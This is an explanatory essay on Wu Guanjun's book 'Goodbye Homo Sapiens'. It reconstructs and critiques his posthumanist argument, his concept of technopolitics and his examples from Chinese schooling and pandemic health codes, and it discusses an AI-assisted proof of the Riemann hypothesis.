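# Wu Guanjun's Goodbye Homo Sapiens (再见智人) on technopolitics and the posthuman condition

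## The book, its author and the ideas it starts from

*Goodbye Homo Sapiens* (再见智人：技术-政治与后人类境况) is a Chinese-language work of political philosophy by Wu Guanjun, a professor at East China Normal University (ECNU) in Shanghai. Peking University Press published it in 2024, according to ECNU's profile *Wu Guanjun*. The subtitle, "Technopolitics and the Posthuman Condition", names the book's two subjects. Technopolitics (技术-政治) is Wu's term for technology and politics considered as a single topic. The posthuman condition is the situation in which technology has made the humanist view of human beings untenable.

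That picture is so familiar that it hardly seems like a theory. In it, human beings differ in kind from animals and machines, they reason and choose for themselves, and the worth of everything else depends on its worth to them. Most constitutions, schools and hospitals are based on some version of it. Goodbye Homo Sapiens proposes giving it up. To follow the book, a newcomer needs to know what the picture contains, who else has attacked it, and how a political theorist in Shanghai came to the subject.

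### The title

智人 (*zhìrén*), the ordinary Chinese name for Homo sapiens, closely follows the Latin and means "wise human". The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus gave the species its Latin name in 1758, making intelligence its defining trait. The Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, contains the same character, 智. Chinese readers therefore see in the book's title a species named after the faculty that engineers are now trying to build into machines.

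再见 (*zàijiàn*) is the everyday word for goodbye. Its two characters mean "again" and "see", much as in the French *au revoir*. Speakers seldom notice this literal meaning, but it can return before a noun, so 再见智人 also reads as "seeing Homo sapiens again". ECNU's English list of Wu's works translates the title literally as *See You Again, Sapiens*. The university's Chinese text puts a comma after 再见, so that the phrase addresses the species, and uses 状况 where the subtitle has 境况. Both words mean "condition", but 境况 is also used in the Chinese title of Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (人的境况), and readers of political philosophy may be reminded of that book.

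The title's 再见 means "goodbye" but literally reads "see again". A farewell implies that something is over, while a second meeting implies that it still exists and deserves another look. Both meanings can apply if people survive but the humanist account of what they are does not, so that we need to look at them afresh. This reading is an inference from the wording of the title and subtitle, and may not be Wu's own.

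Wu's title could suit either a popular or an academic book on posthumanism, but his career points firmly to the academic kind. Much writing about the end of the human means the end literally, with machines or engineered successors taking over. *Critical Posthumanism Now* (2025) distinguishes posthumanism as a theoretical paradigm, now established across large parts of the humanities and social sciences, from a "popular" or "ambient" posthumanism that circulates through images, news and speculative science. The popular kind tends towards dystopia or euphoria about technology, and it often deliberately mixes science fact with science fiction, a genre the text calls "science faction".

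### How Wu came to the subject

Wu earned his doctorate in philosophy at Monash University in Australia. At ECNU, he is dean of the School of Politics and International Relations and heads both the Singularity Institute and the research team on AI governance. So he writes about AI as a political theorist with an institutional stake in how governments handle it.

His earlier work in English was on other subjects. The University of Göttingen's *Guanjun Wu's brief CV* lists *The Great Dragon Fantasy* (2014), which analyzes contemporary Chinese thought using the ideas of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, and a series of Lacanian articles published up to 2021. Lacan taught that a person becomes a subject by entering a language that others made, and that the sense of being a whole, self-directed self is an acquired image with no such unity underneath. A writer who has worked with this theory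 for years has already given up much of the humanist picture before considering computers. The same CV lists technopolitics first among Wu's research interests, ahead of biopolitics and ecopolitics.

Wu also translated *Homo Sacer* by the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben into Chinese (神圣人：至高权力与赤裸生命). In archaic Roman law, the *homo sacer* was a man whom anyone could kill without committing murder but no one could offer in sacrifice. Agamben takes him as the model of "bare life", life without legal or political protection, and argues that sovereign power rests on the ability to decide who falls into that state. On this account, a political decision determines who belongs to the protected community, regardless of their biology. Agamben later also questioned the category of the human with the idea of an "anthropological machine", by which he means the practices that define "the human" by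 excluding what they declare not human.

The titles of Wu's earlier books show how he moved towards the subject of this one. An older East China Normal University profile lists *The Philosophy of Living Together* (2011), whose title names an old question of political theory. 后人类纪的共同生活 (roughly *Shared Life in the Posthuman Age*, 2018) moves that question to a time when we can no longer assume that those living together are human. *Falling into the Singularity: Political Philosophy in the Anthropocene* (2021, second edition 2023) pairs the singularity, a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence outruns human prediction, with the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the stretch of Earth's history in which human activity has become a dominant force on the planet. Together they make humanity look both too powerful for its own good and close to being overtaken. *From Metaverses to Quantum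 Realities: Towards a Posthumanist Political Ontology* (2023) turns to ontology, the theory of what exists. A political ontology is a theory of what kinds of things politics is about, and a posthumanist one cannot assume that people are the only kind. *Goodbye Homo Sapiens* then brings technology and politics together under the single heading of technopolitics.

The articles complicate this tidy progression. East China Normal University summarises "Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Technocene" (2022) as a discussion of whether humans, in a time of ecological upheaval, can cooperate globally as bearers of the same civilisation. The title lists three rival names for the present age, which blame the damage on humankind, capitalism and technology respectively. Asking whether humans can cooperate still makes humanity the main actor. By the university's account, "Two Critical Moments in Contemporary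 Chinese Technopolitics" (2021) analyses China's unique civilisational character in an ecological politics "facing Gaia", the Earth's ecosystem as a whole. This seems at odds with a 2016 article in which Wu treated the discourse of China's "civilizational subjectivity" as the narration of a "fantasmatic unity". Someone who denies that humans have a fixed essence has reason to be careful about attributing one to a civilisation. The summary may be less nuanced than the article, but any posthumanist who also wants to say something about China in particular faces this difficulty.

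### Humanism, posthumanism and transhumanism

Humanism here means the view that human beings have a special nature and rank that set them apart from animals and machines and make them the measure of value. In *Human All Too (Post)Human*, Cotter, DeFazio and colleagues describe the humanism that contemporary theorists question as placing a moral subject at the centre of the world. This subject has free will and self-determination, and carries a universal essence that is the basis of human rights.

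This combines two claims, and a critic can reject one while keeping the other. The first is the factual claim that all human beings, and only they, share a certain nature. The second is the value claim that this nature gives them their rank. Immanuel Kant supplied the classic link between the two when he distinguished things that have a price, and so can be exchanged for an equivalent, from beings that have dignity and therefore have no equivalent. He held that rational beings have dignity because they can give themselves a moral law.

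Posthumanism is a critique of humanism based on the view that humans have no fixed essence and no privileged place above other beings. *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* (2023), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* whose title means roughly "The transhuman, the posthuman and the possible alienation of the human", describes the basic idea of posthumanism as a rejection of anthropocentrism in biology, ethics and ontology. In biology, this means that humans are not the highest point of evolution; in ethics, that human interests are not the only ones that matter for their own sake; and in ontology, that humans are not a basic kind of being separate from everything else. Posthumanists therefore stress how much people have in common with other species and how much they depend on the natural world.

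Transhumanism is the programme of improving human beings by technology, and it keeps humanism's confidence in human self-improvement. The *Twenty-First Century* essay calls it the heir of humanism. In 1486 Giovanni Pico della Mirandola had God tell Adam that he, alone among creatures, could shape himself into whatever form he preferred. Transhumanists want to do this shaping with better tools, including changes to the genes. The essay does find common ground between the two movements, since both regard present human nature as a stage on the way to something else. It also shows how closely these ideas were connected to the daily news for Chinese readers by 2023. It gives the example of two migrations that a small elite longs for, one to other planets and one into virtual worlds, and begins its account of the first with the billionaire Richard Branson's flight to the edge of space in July 2021.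 The metaverse in Wu's title of the same year belongs to the second migration.

The English word "posthumanism" can be read as post-humanism, what comes after a doctrine, or as posthuman-ism, a doctrine about beings who come after us. The usual Chinese term, 后人类主义, leans towards the second reading because it builds on 人类, "humankind". The essay's word for humanism is 人文主义, from 人文, "human culture", so the Chinese term for posthumanism does not show that humanism is what it criticises. Wu uses 后人类主义 in the subtitle of his 2023 book, and readers who take the word at face value may expect a forecast about humanity's successors, when the argument is about a doctrine.

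The three positions differ on the case of a healthy person who wants a safe, effective brain implant to improve their memory.

A humanist will ask how the device affects the person as a free and responsible agent. Few humanists will object if it restores what an injury took away, but they disagree about its use by healthy buyers. Some see it as another tool for pursuing a person's own purposes. Others, including Francis Fukuyama in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), fear that people's equal standing rests on their shared human nature, and that a trade in improvements to that nature will undermine it. Both camps assume that there is a human standard by which to judge the device.

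A transhumanist wants to improve the standard itself. On this view, memory is useful and more of it is better, so the line between curing and enhancing has little moral weight. The remaining questions are practical ones, such as side effects, consent and price. If the implant is good for its first buyers, the worry about equality becomes a reason to make it cheap.

Posthumanists need not be for or against the implant. They object to a premise the other two positions share, that a self exists complete before the surgery and owns its memory, which it now either guards or upgrades. People already remember with the help of notebooks, phones and one another, so on this view the implant changes an arrangement that was never purely human. Posthumanists will want to know who decided what counts as a better memory, which company can change the software after the operation, and what happens to people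 who go without the implant.

These are good questions, but a humanist can fairly reply that they rest on humanist assumptions. A company's access to someone's memory matters because that person has a claim not to be used. If a universal essence is the basis of human rights, as in the definition Cotter and colleagues give, anyone who rejects the essence must find another basis for the rights. Posthumanists answer that the essence was never as universal as its defenders supposed, since those who defined it long excluded slaves, women and colonised peoples. Humanists can reply that the excluded groups won inclusion largely by demanding that others honour the universal claim. Posthumanists can propose other bases for rights, such as the capacity to suffer or mutual dependence. Either would also protect many animals, which most posthumanists would welcome, but neither explains as clearly as the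 humanist doctrine why a court should give the owner of the implant the final say over the firm that made it.

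## Why AI and biotechnology are said to end the humanist picture of the human being

Philosophers attacked the idea of a human essence long before chatbots or gene editing existed, but Wu gives technology a larger role. His subtitle refers to a posthuman *condition*, a situation people are in whether or not they have read posthumanist theory. He therefore needs to show why what AI and biotechnology can do makes the humanist picture fail.

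The following reconstruction of that argument rests on the title and subtitle of *Goodbye Homo Sapiens*, Agamben's theory, and the abstract and reference list of Wu's paper on schooling, *The Posthuman Condition and Chinese Educational Practice* (2019). The book may word or order the steps differently.

1. Humanists hold that human beings share a nature no other being has, and that this nature gives them their rank.
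2. To say what the nature consists in, humanists have mostly named abilities, such as reasoning, speech and self-directed choice.
3. AI systems now match or exceed people in so many of these abilities that the abilities no longer set human beings apart.
4. Biotechnology turns the human body, including what parents pass on to their children, into something people can redesign, so biology does not supply a fixed nature either.
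5. Humanists could choose a new distinguishing mark, but whoever chooses it makes a political decision, and the decision will again leave some people outside.
6. The humanist picture is therefore beyond repair, and political thought has to begin from people and non-human things acting together.

The claim that humanists relied on abilities has good historical support. Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, discusses René Descartes, who described animals and bodily functions as automata obeying mechanical laws and reserved thought for an immaterial mind. Philosophers then used the machine to mark where matter ends and mind begins. A machine that reasons is a serious problem for this tradition, whose members used the word "machine" for things that do not think.

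This self-image also has a Chinese version. Wang (2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* (roughly "The Arrival of Posthuman Civilisation and ChatGPT's Ultimate Question"), recalls that people call themselves 万物之灵, the most intelligent of all creatures, and the only animal with consciousness, speech and reason. Wang asks whether AI could take this position from them, and answers that it could only if it had a humanlike consciousness without the body's limits on memory and endurance. Anyone can test whether a system speaks and reasons by giving it something to say or work out, but no comparable test exists for consciousness. AI therefore threatens the human claim to unique speech and reason much more than the claim to unique consciousness.

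Wu's examples in 2019 were modest. The news reports he cites cover a version of the Go program AlphaGo that beat an earlier version 100 games to 0 after teaching itself for three days, software that wrote earthquake bulletins, and 60,000 job cuts at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn as robots replaced workers. None of these reports concerns biotechnology, though he also cites Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, which deals with both AI and biotechnology. Other Chinese philosophers discuss biotechnology more directly. Han Shuifa (2019), in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), names gene editing alongside AI as a cause of change in human nature.

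People may still place humans above everything else even if technology changes human nature. Li and Wang (2020), in *Post-human Social Landscapes and Artificial Intelligence*, agree that AI has shaken the belief in a stable human nature. They describe three posthuman societies, one built on automated industry, one on cyborgs (people with technology built into their bodies) and one on the singularity, and list anthropocentrism among the currents of thought behind these visions. People could fill their factories with intelligent machines and still treat human interests as the only ones that count. To conclude that the technology ends humanism, Wu also needs the claim that the humanist picture is beyond repair, and he relies on Agamben for that claim.

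### The anthropological machine

The "machine" that Agamben described in *The Open* (2002) is a way of sorting beings into human and non-human. He finds an early trace of it in the name Homo sapiens. In his classification of nature, Linnaeus gave no bodily trait to identify the genus Homo, only the maxim *nosce te ipsum*, "know yourself". Agamben concludes that the human is the animal that must recognise itself as human in order to be human. If no trait determines who is human, people have to decide it themselves.

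His account of how they do so is easiest to follow through the example of speech. The nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel, looking for a link between apes and humans, imagined an ape-man with a nearly human body and no language, which makes speech the mark of the human. But children are born without speech and acquire a language that earlier generations made, so a being with a human body and no speech is already human in body but not yet human by the standard of speech. Anyone who uses speech as the mark has to decide whether to count this being as human, and the decision then applies to actual people who resemble it.

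Agamben distinguishes a modern and an ancient way of deciding who counts as human. In the modern way, people take someone who is plainly human and isolate something supposedly less than human within them; his examples include the Jew under Nazism and the patient in an irreversible coma. In the ancient way, they take an outsider, such as a slave or a barbarian, and treat that person as an animal in human form. Both leave someone between human and animal, reduced to bare life. People who define "human" by contrast with those they exclude also keep needing someone to exclude. *Machine anthropology or will robots talk about us behind our back?* describes this process as humans constantly recreating themselves "in reference to, and against, the animal". Agamben wants people to stop this "anthropological machine" rather than draw a fairer line.

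Wu applied the theory to AI in an article, apparently from 2018, called 神圣人、机器人与“人类学机器” ("Homo Sacer, Robots and the 'Anthropological Machine'"). The Chinese word for robot, 机器人, literally means "machine person" and ends in the same character as 神圣人, Wu's rendering of *homo sacer*. This link, lost in English, places the robot among excluded persons. The rest of the argument is inferred here from the title and Agamben's scheme.

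On that inference, the robot takes the place of the animal. People used to define the human being by what animals cannot do, and now they use what computers cannot do. When a program manages one of these things, they propose another. Su (2024) gives an unintended example in *From "Anthropocene" to "Human-Computer World"*. Su wants educators to break with anthropocentrism, but also proposes 创变性, roughly the power to create and transform, as what separates people from machines. Agamben would recognise this procedure, which sets a new mark of the human that some people will have less of than others.

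One weakness of the comparison is that the people excluded in Agamben's cases suffer from their exclusion, while a chatbot loses nothing by not being counted as human unless it has interests of its own. Skill at Go is not evidence of such interests. The argument is much stronger when it concerns people. If "what machines cannot do" becomes the measure of human worth, a patient with dementia scores badly, and so does a translator whose work a program now does better. *Machine anthropology* imagines a future AI studying humanity as its object, but this reversal would keep the sorting that Agamben objects to and change only who does it.

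### Schooling as an investment

Wu's paper on schooling applies the argument to a familiar concern of Chinese parents, and begins with their anxiety about education. His sources include press reports on "shouting mothers" (吼妈) who supervise homework, a survey on suicidal thoughts among secondary pupils, and a warning from Han Zheng, then Shanghai's Party secretary, that officials would be letting children down if they left the tutoring market alone.

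Wu argues that families treat schooling as an investment, putting in money and years of the child's time and expecting a good job in return. A child who started primary school in 2019 will typically finish university around 2035, so the return depends on the labour market sixteen years later. AI makes the investment riskier because nobody can tell parents which occupations will still need people by then. Wu sees this uncertainty as the deepest cause of their anxiety.

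His own references give some reason to doubt the word "deepest". They include a 2009 study of anxiety among secondary pupils and a 2010 article that attributes the risk of investing in higher education to graduates' trouble finding work while factories were short of migrant labour. Both predate AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the champion Lee Sedol. Parents already had plenty to worry about, so AI has more plausibly added to an old risk than created it.

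Wu concludes from this risk that education could either end or become lifelong. It could end if families pay for schooling only because of the return, since they would lose their reason to pay when the return disappears.

"Lifelong" education usually means evening classes and retraining. Wu includes these but adds two more radical changes. One is to stop seeing education as a straight line along which a child advances by stages to finished adulthood, storing up accurate pictures of the world. He would replace this idea with the actor-network, which he takes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. An actor in Latour's sense is anything that makes a difference to what happens. In a mathematics lesson, the actors include the pupil, the teacher, the exam syllabus and the homework app. Learning is then a change in the whole network, and since the network keeps changing, there is no age at which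 a person has finished. This would explain why Wu calls such education lifelong.

Wu also wants to replace adults' one-way instruction of children with "intra-actions" among all the actors, including non-human ones. The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad coined the word. "Interaction" suggests that two complete things meet and affect each other, whereas in an intra-action the things become what they are through the relation. For example, when a pupil learns to write with an AI tutor, the pupil's style develops through their work together, rather than existing beforehand for the tutor to correct. Teachers and parents then have to adjust to a pupil who already writes that way.

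This idea of education is coherent, but it does not depend on AI. Wu cites Richard Edwards's 2012 chapter "Lifelong learning: a post-human condition?", written years before the programs that worry Wu's parents. Wu also asks whether education was ever merely humanist. He ends by rereading Chinese educational thought from before the Qin unification of 221 BCE through Gilles Deleuze, a French philosopher who described things as processes of becoming. If those texts already contain a non-humanist idea of education, AI gives people an occasion to recover it, but the argument for doing so has to come from the texts.

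The choice between the end of education and lifelong education also leaves out the humanist answer. In *The Augmented Human and the Future of EducA(I)tion*, Vendramin describes the inherited purpose of education as leading the pupil into humanity. Vendramin doubts that this definition can stand unchanged, but it does not depend on education leading to paid work. A pupil who reads poetry to understand other people has the same reason to do so after the job market collapses. Wu's reference list includes Leo Strauss's "What Is Liberal Education?", a well-known defence of education for its own sake. If schooling failed as an investment, that would refute an economic view of education and might even strengthen the humanist one.

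Parents could also respond to the risk by spending more on schooling. Places at the best universities will be scarce regardless of AI, and a family that fears there will be fewer good jobs has a stronger motive to get its child ahead of the others. Children would then get more of the schooling Wu describes, with less chance of a good job at the end. Wu considers neither possibility in his abstract.

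### The Riemann hypothesis and the claim about ability

Humanists could easily answer Wu's cases from 2019. Go has fixed rules, and writing an earthquake bulletin is mostly filling in a template, so they could say that machines did well at narrow tasks but that only humans could still do long, original reasoning.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean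 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with separate computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Mathematical proof has been a standard example of pure reason since Plato, but it can no longer support the claim that human beings hold a special rank.

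People still contributed much to the result. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem, generations of mathematicians decided it was worth solving, and Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Wu's actor-network describes this rather well, since a mathematician, a model and a proof checker together produced what none of them had produced alone. But treating all three simply as actors leaves out a new development, that the model was well ahead of the mathematician by the end.

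The proof is a problem for Han, who offers the most direct way to repair humanism. Han argues that people raise their own intellectual powers as they invent and improve AI, and that from now on they must consciously promote their own evolution. Humanism would then require continued self-improvement instead of a fixed human nature, which puts Han close to the transhumanism that *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* calls humanism's heir. This repair works only if people can keep up with AI. A 17-million-line proof adds far more to what mathematicians can rely on than to what any of them can follow, and even the shorter version that Rubinstein also checked has 76,000 lines.

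The proof doesn't show whether Claude is conscious or wants anything. Lean accepts a correct step whether or not finding it involved any experience, so it is still unknown whether Wang's condition for losing the throne has been met. The proof doesn't lower anybody's worth either, since nobody's dignity suffered during the 167 years when no human could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Does the conclusion follow?

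If machines reasoned as well as people or better, a humanism that bases human standing on abilities only humans have would be false. A Kantian could still save much of humanism, because Kant attached dignity to all rational beings, not just to one species. If a machine could give itself a moral law, a Kantian would have to grant it dignity, and people would keep theirs but no longer be the only ones who have it.

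Many humanists do not base their picture of the human being on abilities. For some, belonging to the human species is enough. A child of human parents belongs to it however well computers do mathematics, so against this view Wu's argument depends on biotechnology, where it is weak. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. A court later sent him to prison, but nobody concluded that the girls were not human. The editing altered a trait but not their descent. Generations of heavier redesign might produce beings whose membership in the species is unclear, and the claim about biotechnology could then come true, but for now it is a forecast. Some philosophers would also dispute that the "posthuman condition" already exists, among them Wei and Ma in *An Investigation of Cyborg's Survival from the Perspective of Technological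 Phenomenology*.

A better posthumanist objection is that species membership seems morally arbitrary. Peter Singer has long compared a preference for one's own species with racism. Bernard Williams answered in "The Human Prejudice" that people may care especially about human beings without supposing that humans have special cosmic importance. His position is defensible, but it claims less than classic humanism because it no longer makes human beings the measure of all value. Wu does not discuss the point in his abstract. Agamben would reply that somebody must still decide who counts as a member of the species.

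Other humanists appeal to vulnerability, because people fall ill, depend on one another and die. No advance in AI has changed this, but pigs also fall ill and die, so vulnerability does not set humans apart from other animals. This may not trouble a critical posthumanist at all. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) directs the critique at humanism's "exclusivity" and hubris, and explicitly spares its cultural, moral and scientific achievements. On that account, a humanist who appeals to vulnerability and a critical posthumanist could agree about nearly every hospital patient but disagree about eating animals.

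Moral standing is a harder problem for Wu. Su accepts that a posthuman age is coming but still wants education to hold to the principle that human beings are ends (人是目的), Kant's rule against using people merely as means. This position is consistent as long as the principle does not rest on the creative power that is supposed to separate people from machines, since the next model may have that power too. Wu's closest answer in the paper is to treat non-humans as actors. But an actor in Latour's sense is anything that makes a difference, while moral standing concerns what others owe to someone. A homework app makes a difference to a child's evening, but nobody owes it anything. The actor-network therefore does not supply the new basis for rights that a posthumanist needs.

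An objection has also come from Wu's own school at ECNU. Dai (2024), in *Technological Singularity and Its Limitations*, uses Lacan and the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek to defend a "negative subject", which Dai calls the solid core that remains after we fall into the singularity. In this tradition, the subject is a lack, the gap that remains because no image or description fully captures a person. Since this lack is not an ability, a machine cannot outperform humans at it. Wu's 2019 references still include two of Lacan's seminars, so he knows this position well. It does not support the humanist belief in a sovereign, self-directed self, but it suggests that something particular to human subjects could outlast their loss of rank. Wu's abstract contains no reply to Dai's objection.

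The remaining claim is that every new boundary will exclude someone. People have abused the boundary of the human, often terribly, but that does not show that we should abandon it. Southern states in the US used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Congress suspended the tests but kept the rule that citizens elect the government, because the tests violated that rule.

Agamben can make the stronger claim that exclusion is part of drawing the line, not just a misuse of it. This is convincing for lines based on ability, since some people will always fall below any standard of reason or speech. It is much less convincing for a rule that counts everyone born of human parents as human. The Nazis murdered people who met that rule, but they did so by replacing it with another criterion. Agamben can answer that a rule gives little protection when those in power decide whether to apply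 it. That is true, but it is also true of any rule a posthumanist might prefer. A law that protected every being able to suffer would still need officials to decide which beings those are.

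## What Wu means by technopolitics

Wu's term technopolitics (技术-政治) appears to mean the study of how people and technical devices together settle what anyone may do, on the assumption that neither technology nor politics can be properly described without the other. It covers arrangements in which officials leave software part of the decision about whom a rule applies to, as they now often do. For example, a camera reads a number plate, a database finds the owner, and a fine arrives by post. This definition of the term is a reconstruction from the form of the word, East China Normal University's one-sentence summaries of two articles, and the theories Wu uses in his paper on schooling, so his own wording in the book may differ.

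The hyphen in 技术-政治 means that neither noun is subordinate to the other. In Chinese compounds the first noun normally modifies the second, so 技术政治 without a hyphen reads as "technological politics", a kind of politics, and 政治技术 as "political technology", a kind of technology. East China Normal University's profile of Wu prints the title of his 2021 article without the hyphen and that of his 2024 book with it, so he may have added it as his view of the subject became firmer. The hyphen is weak evidence of his view, though, because the same profile describes his research as following an axis of "technology-art-physics-politics-education", which joins fields that can be studied separately, such as physics and education.

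### Regulation, effects and inseparability

Latour liked to discuss the speed bump, which the French call a *gendarme couché*, a policeman lying down. One can see it as politics regulating technology, since the town council decides whether to install bumps and how high to make them. One can also see it as technology having political effects, since bumps slow ambulances as well as cars and push traffic into the next street, whose residents may have had no say.

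Both statements treat the council and the concrete as separate things that act on each other. A stronger claim is that they are inseparable. The speed limit on that road is partly a by-law and partly a ridge of concrete, and describing only the by-law would not explain why drivers who have never read it slow down.

Wu most probably holds that technology and politics are inseparable. In his paper on schooling, he adopts Latour's concept of the actor-network and Barad's idea that things become what they are through their relations. Someone who accepts both can hardly think that technology and politics are each fully formed before they interact. The title of his 2023 book, which includes the phrase "posthumanist political ontology", also suggests this view.

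Taken literally, the claim that technology and politics are inseparable is too strong, because an engineer can explain how a camera sensor turns light into a signal without mentioning any government. The claim is plausible for technology in use, where a device works only because people have agreed to act on its output. But then it is also true of very old devices. Athenians chose their jurors with the *kleroterion*, a stone slab with slots for citizens' name tags, and nobody could describe an Athenian court of the fourth century BCE well without mentioning it. If technology and politics were already inseparable in Athens, their inseparability can't be what is new about the posthuman condition. Wu needs to identify some further change, most likely that devices now sort people using data the devices have recorded about them, whereas the *kleroterion* picked jurors at random.

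Other scholars use similar terms for different ideas. Chu's (2024) *Characteristics and Construction of the Theoretical Paradigm of "Political Technology"* describes technology as an independent revolutionary force that entered history with modern industry. In Chu's account, scholars responded with a political science of technology, which examines technology's political problems philosophically. Chu wants to move on to "political technology" (政治技术), a more practical field meant to widen people's methods for understanding and changing the world. In Chu's theory, people still use technology as a tool, which makes the theory easier to turn into advice for governments than Wu's concept, but harder to combine with posthumanism.

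Historians writing in English have used "technopolitics" in at least two ways, and Wu's meaning is closer to Timothy Mitchell's than to Gabrielle Hecht's. Hecht, writing about French nuclear reactors, meant the practice of designing or using technology to pursue political goals. Mitchell, who wrote "techno-politics", traced how dams, wartime fertiliser shortages and a mosquito together produced a malaria epidemic in Egypt in 1942 that no planner had intended or could control.

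Much of the research on China concerns state projects, which fits Hecht's sense of the term better. Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, writes of the "technopolitical visions and realities" of China's social credit system, a set of records and blacklists that authorities use to reward and punish people and firms. Knight follows Chinese officials and engineers from the late Qing dynasty onwards and concludes that, despite their talk of "scientific objectivity", ideology has mattered most. This conclusion places politics above technology, a ranking that Wu's hyphen seems designed to avoid.

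Knight's history also shows why Wu's claim that technology and politics are inseparable matters to Chinese readers. Reformers around 1900 argued over the right balance between Chinese "essence" (体) and Western "usefulness" (用). Those who hoped to import the useful part without changing the essence assumed that the two could be separated. If Wu is right, they were mistaken, because a state that adopts a technology also changes its politics.

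### China, Gaia and global cooperation

Wu applied the concept to his own country in "Two Critical Moments in Contemporary Chinese Technopolitics" (2021). The university's summary doesn't specify the two moments. It describes the civilisational character China displays when "facing Gaia", using a word for character, 品格, that usually implies praise.

Knight compares two moments that would fit such a title, although Wu may have had quite different ones in mind. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping told an audience of scientists that technology would restart China's farms and factories. In September 2020 Xi Jinping told a similar audience that he also wanted technology to serve environmental protection and public health. A Chinese ecological politics could have taken shape between those two speeches.

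The idea of Gaia comes from the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis, who proposed in the 1970s that living things help keep the Earth habitable. Latour made the idea political. In *Planetary Computation And The Pattern That Connects*, written a week after Latour's death in October 2022, Gardels describes Latour's ultimate project as dismantling the conceptual division between humans and nature. The Earth used to be the setting for disputes between states. Now people burn coal, frozen ground thaws and releases methane, the sea rises, and governments have to move a city. Gaia counts as an actor in this chain of events, though it has no intentions and nobody can negotiate with it.

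Latour insisted that Gaia is many living and non-living things altering one another's surroundings, not the single whole in the university's description. This difference affects the politics because if Gaia were a single being, humanity could face it as a single being too, but many interacting local reactions affect Bangladesh and Siberia quite differently.

The appeal to a distinctive Chinese character is the weakest part of Wu's argument as the summary reports it. Knight describes China as an active participant in a worldwide discussion about technology and government. Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), came to Tsinghua University in 1935. Chinese planners later borrowed Soviet institutions, and the engineer Qian Xuesen brought American methods home in 1955. If technology and politics are inseparable, some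 foreign politics came with these imports. Wu could answer that China combined these foreign influences in a distinctive way, but that argument would apply equally to any other country.

His December 2022 article on the Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Technocene starts from a different idea of civilisation, as something all human beings share. The university's account of the article includes its question about global cooperation but not Wu's answer. What countries would need to cooperate on depends on which of the three names in the title is right. If humankind as a whole caused the damage, everybody would have to show restraint. If capitalism did, governments would have to confront the owners of capital, including those in their own countries. If technology did, governments would have to agree on which machines to build. Wu's subtitle joins political economy to political ecology, so he probably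 combines these explanations instead of choosing one. Combining them doesn't settle who has to give something up first, which is the question that usually stalls climate negotiations.

### The health code

Wu also wrote about the pandemic health codes in an article, apparently from 2020, called 健康码、数字人与余数生命 ("Health Codes, Digital People and Remainder Lives"). The following account takes only the article's title from Wu, and its facts come from others.

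Hangzhou and Shenzhen had introduced health code apps by mid-February 2020, according to Zhao's *China's Health Code* (2022). The apps gave each user a coloured QR code. With some local variation, a green code let its holder move around, a yellow one required seven days of quarantine at home, and a red one fourteen. The codes replaced paper health declarations and printed permits for work and travel. The data included times, locations and personal interactions, according to Zhang's *China's Covid-19 health code*. Zhang describes a Beijing resident, William Wei, who went to the Olympic Green for a run. When he scanned the QR code at the entrance, a pop-up appeared on his phone and he could not go in.

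余数 is the remainder in division, and it shares the character 数, "number", with 数字人, "digital people". The title suggests that the state first turns people into numbers, and that some lives are then left over. An old man without a smartphone fits this description, since he may be healthy but has no code to show the guard. Wei's trouble was different, because the system had counted him and still kept him out. Agamben's term "bare life", meaning life without any legal protection, would exaggerate both cases, because quarantine ended after a fixed time and a relative or neighbourhood worker could sometimes vouch for the man without a phone.

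The inseparability claim holds up fairly well here. A red square has no meaning without a quarantine rule, and officials could hardly have updated the status of every resident of a large city on paper. But paper permits had earlier done the same job more crudely, and Liu's *Old Regime, New Tech* (2021) argues that the apps were not cutting-edge and that the pandemic response still relied on immense manpower. In December 2022 the central government told local authorities to stop checking codes in most public places, so the colours no longer decided who could enter them, although the software still worked.

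Someone who thinks that politics regulates technology will take the end of the health code checks as proof. Wu could reply that a code no guard checks is just a picture on a phone, so the code was never a health code by itself. Both are right. Politics and technology were inseparable in the health code, since a good description of it needs both the rule and the software. But they were very unequal, because the government could end the checks by order and the software could not keep them going.

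### Whom to hold responsible

If the pop-up on Wei's phone was a mistake, several parties could be to blame. In *Governing with health code*, Sun and Wang (2022) treat the code as a new social infrastructure. They worked through the app step by step and read the documents behind it. They see the power of the party-state in the system but deny that this power is monolithic. Thornton (2023) describes how the authorities suddenly passed power down to urban subdistricts and neighbourhood organisations, which operate just outside the official state and gained new technical tools at the same time. Zhang adds a motive, since officials feared an outbreak, or losing their jobs, if they missed a case. They risked much less by keeping a healthy runner out of a park.

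Wu's concept is useful at this stage because an investigator who follows it will look at the databases, the alert threshold, the neighbourhood office and the rules for dismissing officials, rather than stopping at "the algorithm" or "the state". But to blame someone, the investigator also has to know who had a duty to Wei and could have acted otherwise, and some contributors to the error, such as a phone signal, had no duty to anyone.

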